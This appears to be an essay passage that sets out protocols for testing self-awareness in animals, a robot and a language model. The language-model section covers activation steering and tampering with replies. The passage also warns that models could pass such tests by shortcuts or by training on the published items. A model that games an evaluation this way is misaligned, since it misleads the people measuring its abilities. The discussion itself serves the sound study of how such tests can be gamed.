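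These rules lead to somewhat different experiments for each kind of subject. For an animal that can touch its own body, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Find a mark that the animal tries to remove when it can see it directly. Publish the criteria before going further.
2. Let some animals live with a mirror, and others with a companion behind clear glass, for the same length of time.
3. Mark each animal where only a mirror can show the mark, and use a sham mark in half the sessions. Compare a mirror, a dull panel, live video and delayed video. The people who count the touches must not know which kind of mark the animal has.
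4. With no mark on its body, show the animal a marked photograph of itself and an equally marked photograph of a familiar companion.
5. Take the mirror away for a month, bring it back, and watch what the unmarked animal does first.
6. Ask another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

The experimenters never reward any response with food. Together, the controls rule out touch, habit and a reflex to the mark as explanations for passing, provided the animal knows the companion's face about as well as its own. Retesting the animal after a month without a mirror shows whether recognition lasts.

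One shortcut remains possible, as it did in the wrasse experiments. The animal may have learned from the mirror that whatever happens to the figure in it also happens to its own body. On Heyes's account, using this rule would not be a shortcut. Adding more images would not exclude the rule, because it works for every image of the familiar figure.

### A protocol for a robot

With a robot, the experimenters need to find out how much of the answer its designers supplied:

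1. The designers publish everything they built in, including body models, labelled pictures and rules about mirrors. They then stop changing the program, and a different team designs the test.
2. The robot faces a screen showing several identical robots in motion. Its own image is there in only half the trials, and it may answer that none of them is itself.
3. Someone fixes a tall pole to its back, where only a mirror shows it, and sends it on an errand that usually takes it through a low doorway. In other trials, the pole is on an identical robot beside it.
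4. The team repeats the errand with a delayed image, and again with a false note saying that the robot has no pole.
5. The engineers switch off parts of the program one at a time and see which ones the robot needs in order to succeed.

The robot passes if it avoids the doorway only when the pole is on its own back. A program that always picks the best match would fail on the screen that doesn't show the robot, and a program that only reaches for marks would not take the pole into account. The errand also tests whether the robot uses what it sees for a purpose nobody mentioned.

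A robot could still pass by combining three programs that engineers have mostly built already: one like Nico's that matches movements, one that notices changes in its appearance, and one that plans a route for a body of a given height. No step requires it to think about itself as itself. The experimenters could at least confirm that it passed this way by reading the program and switching parts off. A robot running on a large pretrained model would be harder to inspect, and the gaming problem would return.

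### A protocol for a language model

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey, proposes four criteria for introspection that are a useful starting point for testing a language model. The model's report about an internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that says it is a neural network because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but fails the second requirement. The dependence must also be internal, so the model can't be inferring its state from its own earlier words. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it. If someone pushes a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", this shows only that it was inclined to say the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only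 indirect evidence on this last criterion.

A protocol could combine these criteria with the design rules:

1. Hold ordinary conversations without mentioning a test. In some, replace a word in the model's reply with one that spoils it. In others, make the same change to another speaker's words.
2. Record whether the model objects before anyone asks. Only then ask whether it meant the word.
3. In some trials, plant a representation of the inserted word in the activations that came before it, as Lindsey did. Use an unrelated word as the sham, and repeat both when another character is speaking.
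4. In some conversations, tell the model that someone has altered its reply when nobody has.
5. Train a different model to predict the first model's verdicts from the transcripts alone, and count only the first model's advantage over it.
6. Repeat the experiment with a model whose training text contained no accounts of altered replies, mirror tests or introspection.

The second model has to be a different one, because a copy of the original reading an unaltered conversation would compute the same activations and so have the same information about why a word was there. The original can have information that a copy lacks only when experimenters plant something that the transcript does not record.

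It would also help to know whether the model uses the same internal signal outside the test. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open models have an internal mark that labels text as their own. In several cases, editing a few directions in the activations stopped the model from recognising its own text. It also changed the role a model took in a game that involved no questions about authorship, so the signal affected more than the model's answers to such questions.

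A model might still pass without self-awareness if developers had trained it to detect tampering with its replies. It could compare each word with the activations that led up to it, only in the assistant's turns, and object when the two didn't match. This check might pass every step, including the comparison with the other character, because training would have tied it to the assistant's own words. The immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones in a similarly specialised way, and nobody takes that as evidence of self-awareness. Training the model without accounts of such tests would make this shortcut less likely, but people could fail to remove some of them.

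### Whether behaviour could exclude every shortcut

No behavioural test can exclude every shortcut, because an engineer could in principle build a machine that stores any finite list of questions and correct responses. Udell and Schwitzgebel conclude more generally in *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* (Nautilus) that outward behaviour never proves consciousness, because a well-designed machine could always fake it. The same holds for self-awareness.

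A test does not need to rule out every other possibility, only to make a pass improbable without self-awareness. That depends on how the subject acquired its abilities. Nobody taught a wild-caught wrasse how to respond to marked photographs, and there is no obvious way evolution could have supplied those responses. If an untrained animal passes a long series of unfamiliar tests, it becomes hard to believe that it uses a separate trick for each. The learned rule about the figure in the mirror remains a serious rival explanation because it is a single simple mechanism that predicts all the results.

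Publishing a test can make it easier for later models to pass without self-awareness, because developers may train them on the questions or the questions may turn up in their training text. A published protocol for chimpanzees can stay in use for fifty years, but one for language models would need new, unpublished items for each generation of models. Even then, the experimenters would have to look at a model's activations to find out how it had passed.
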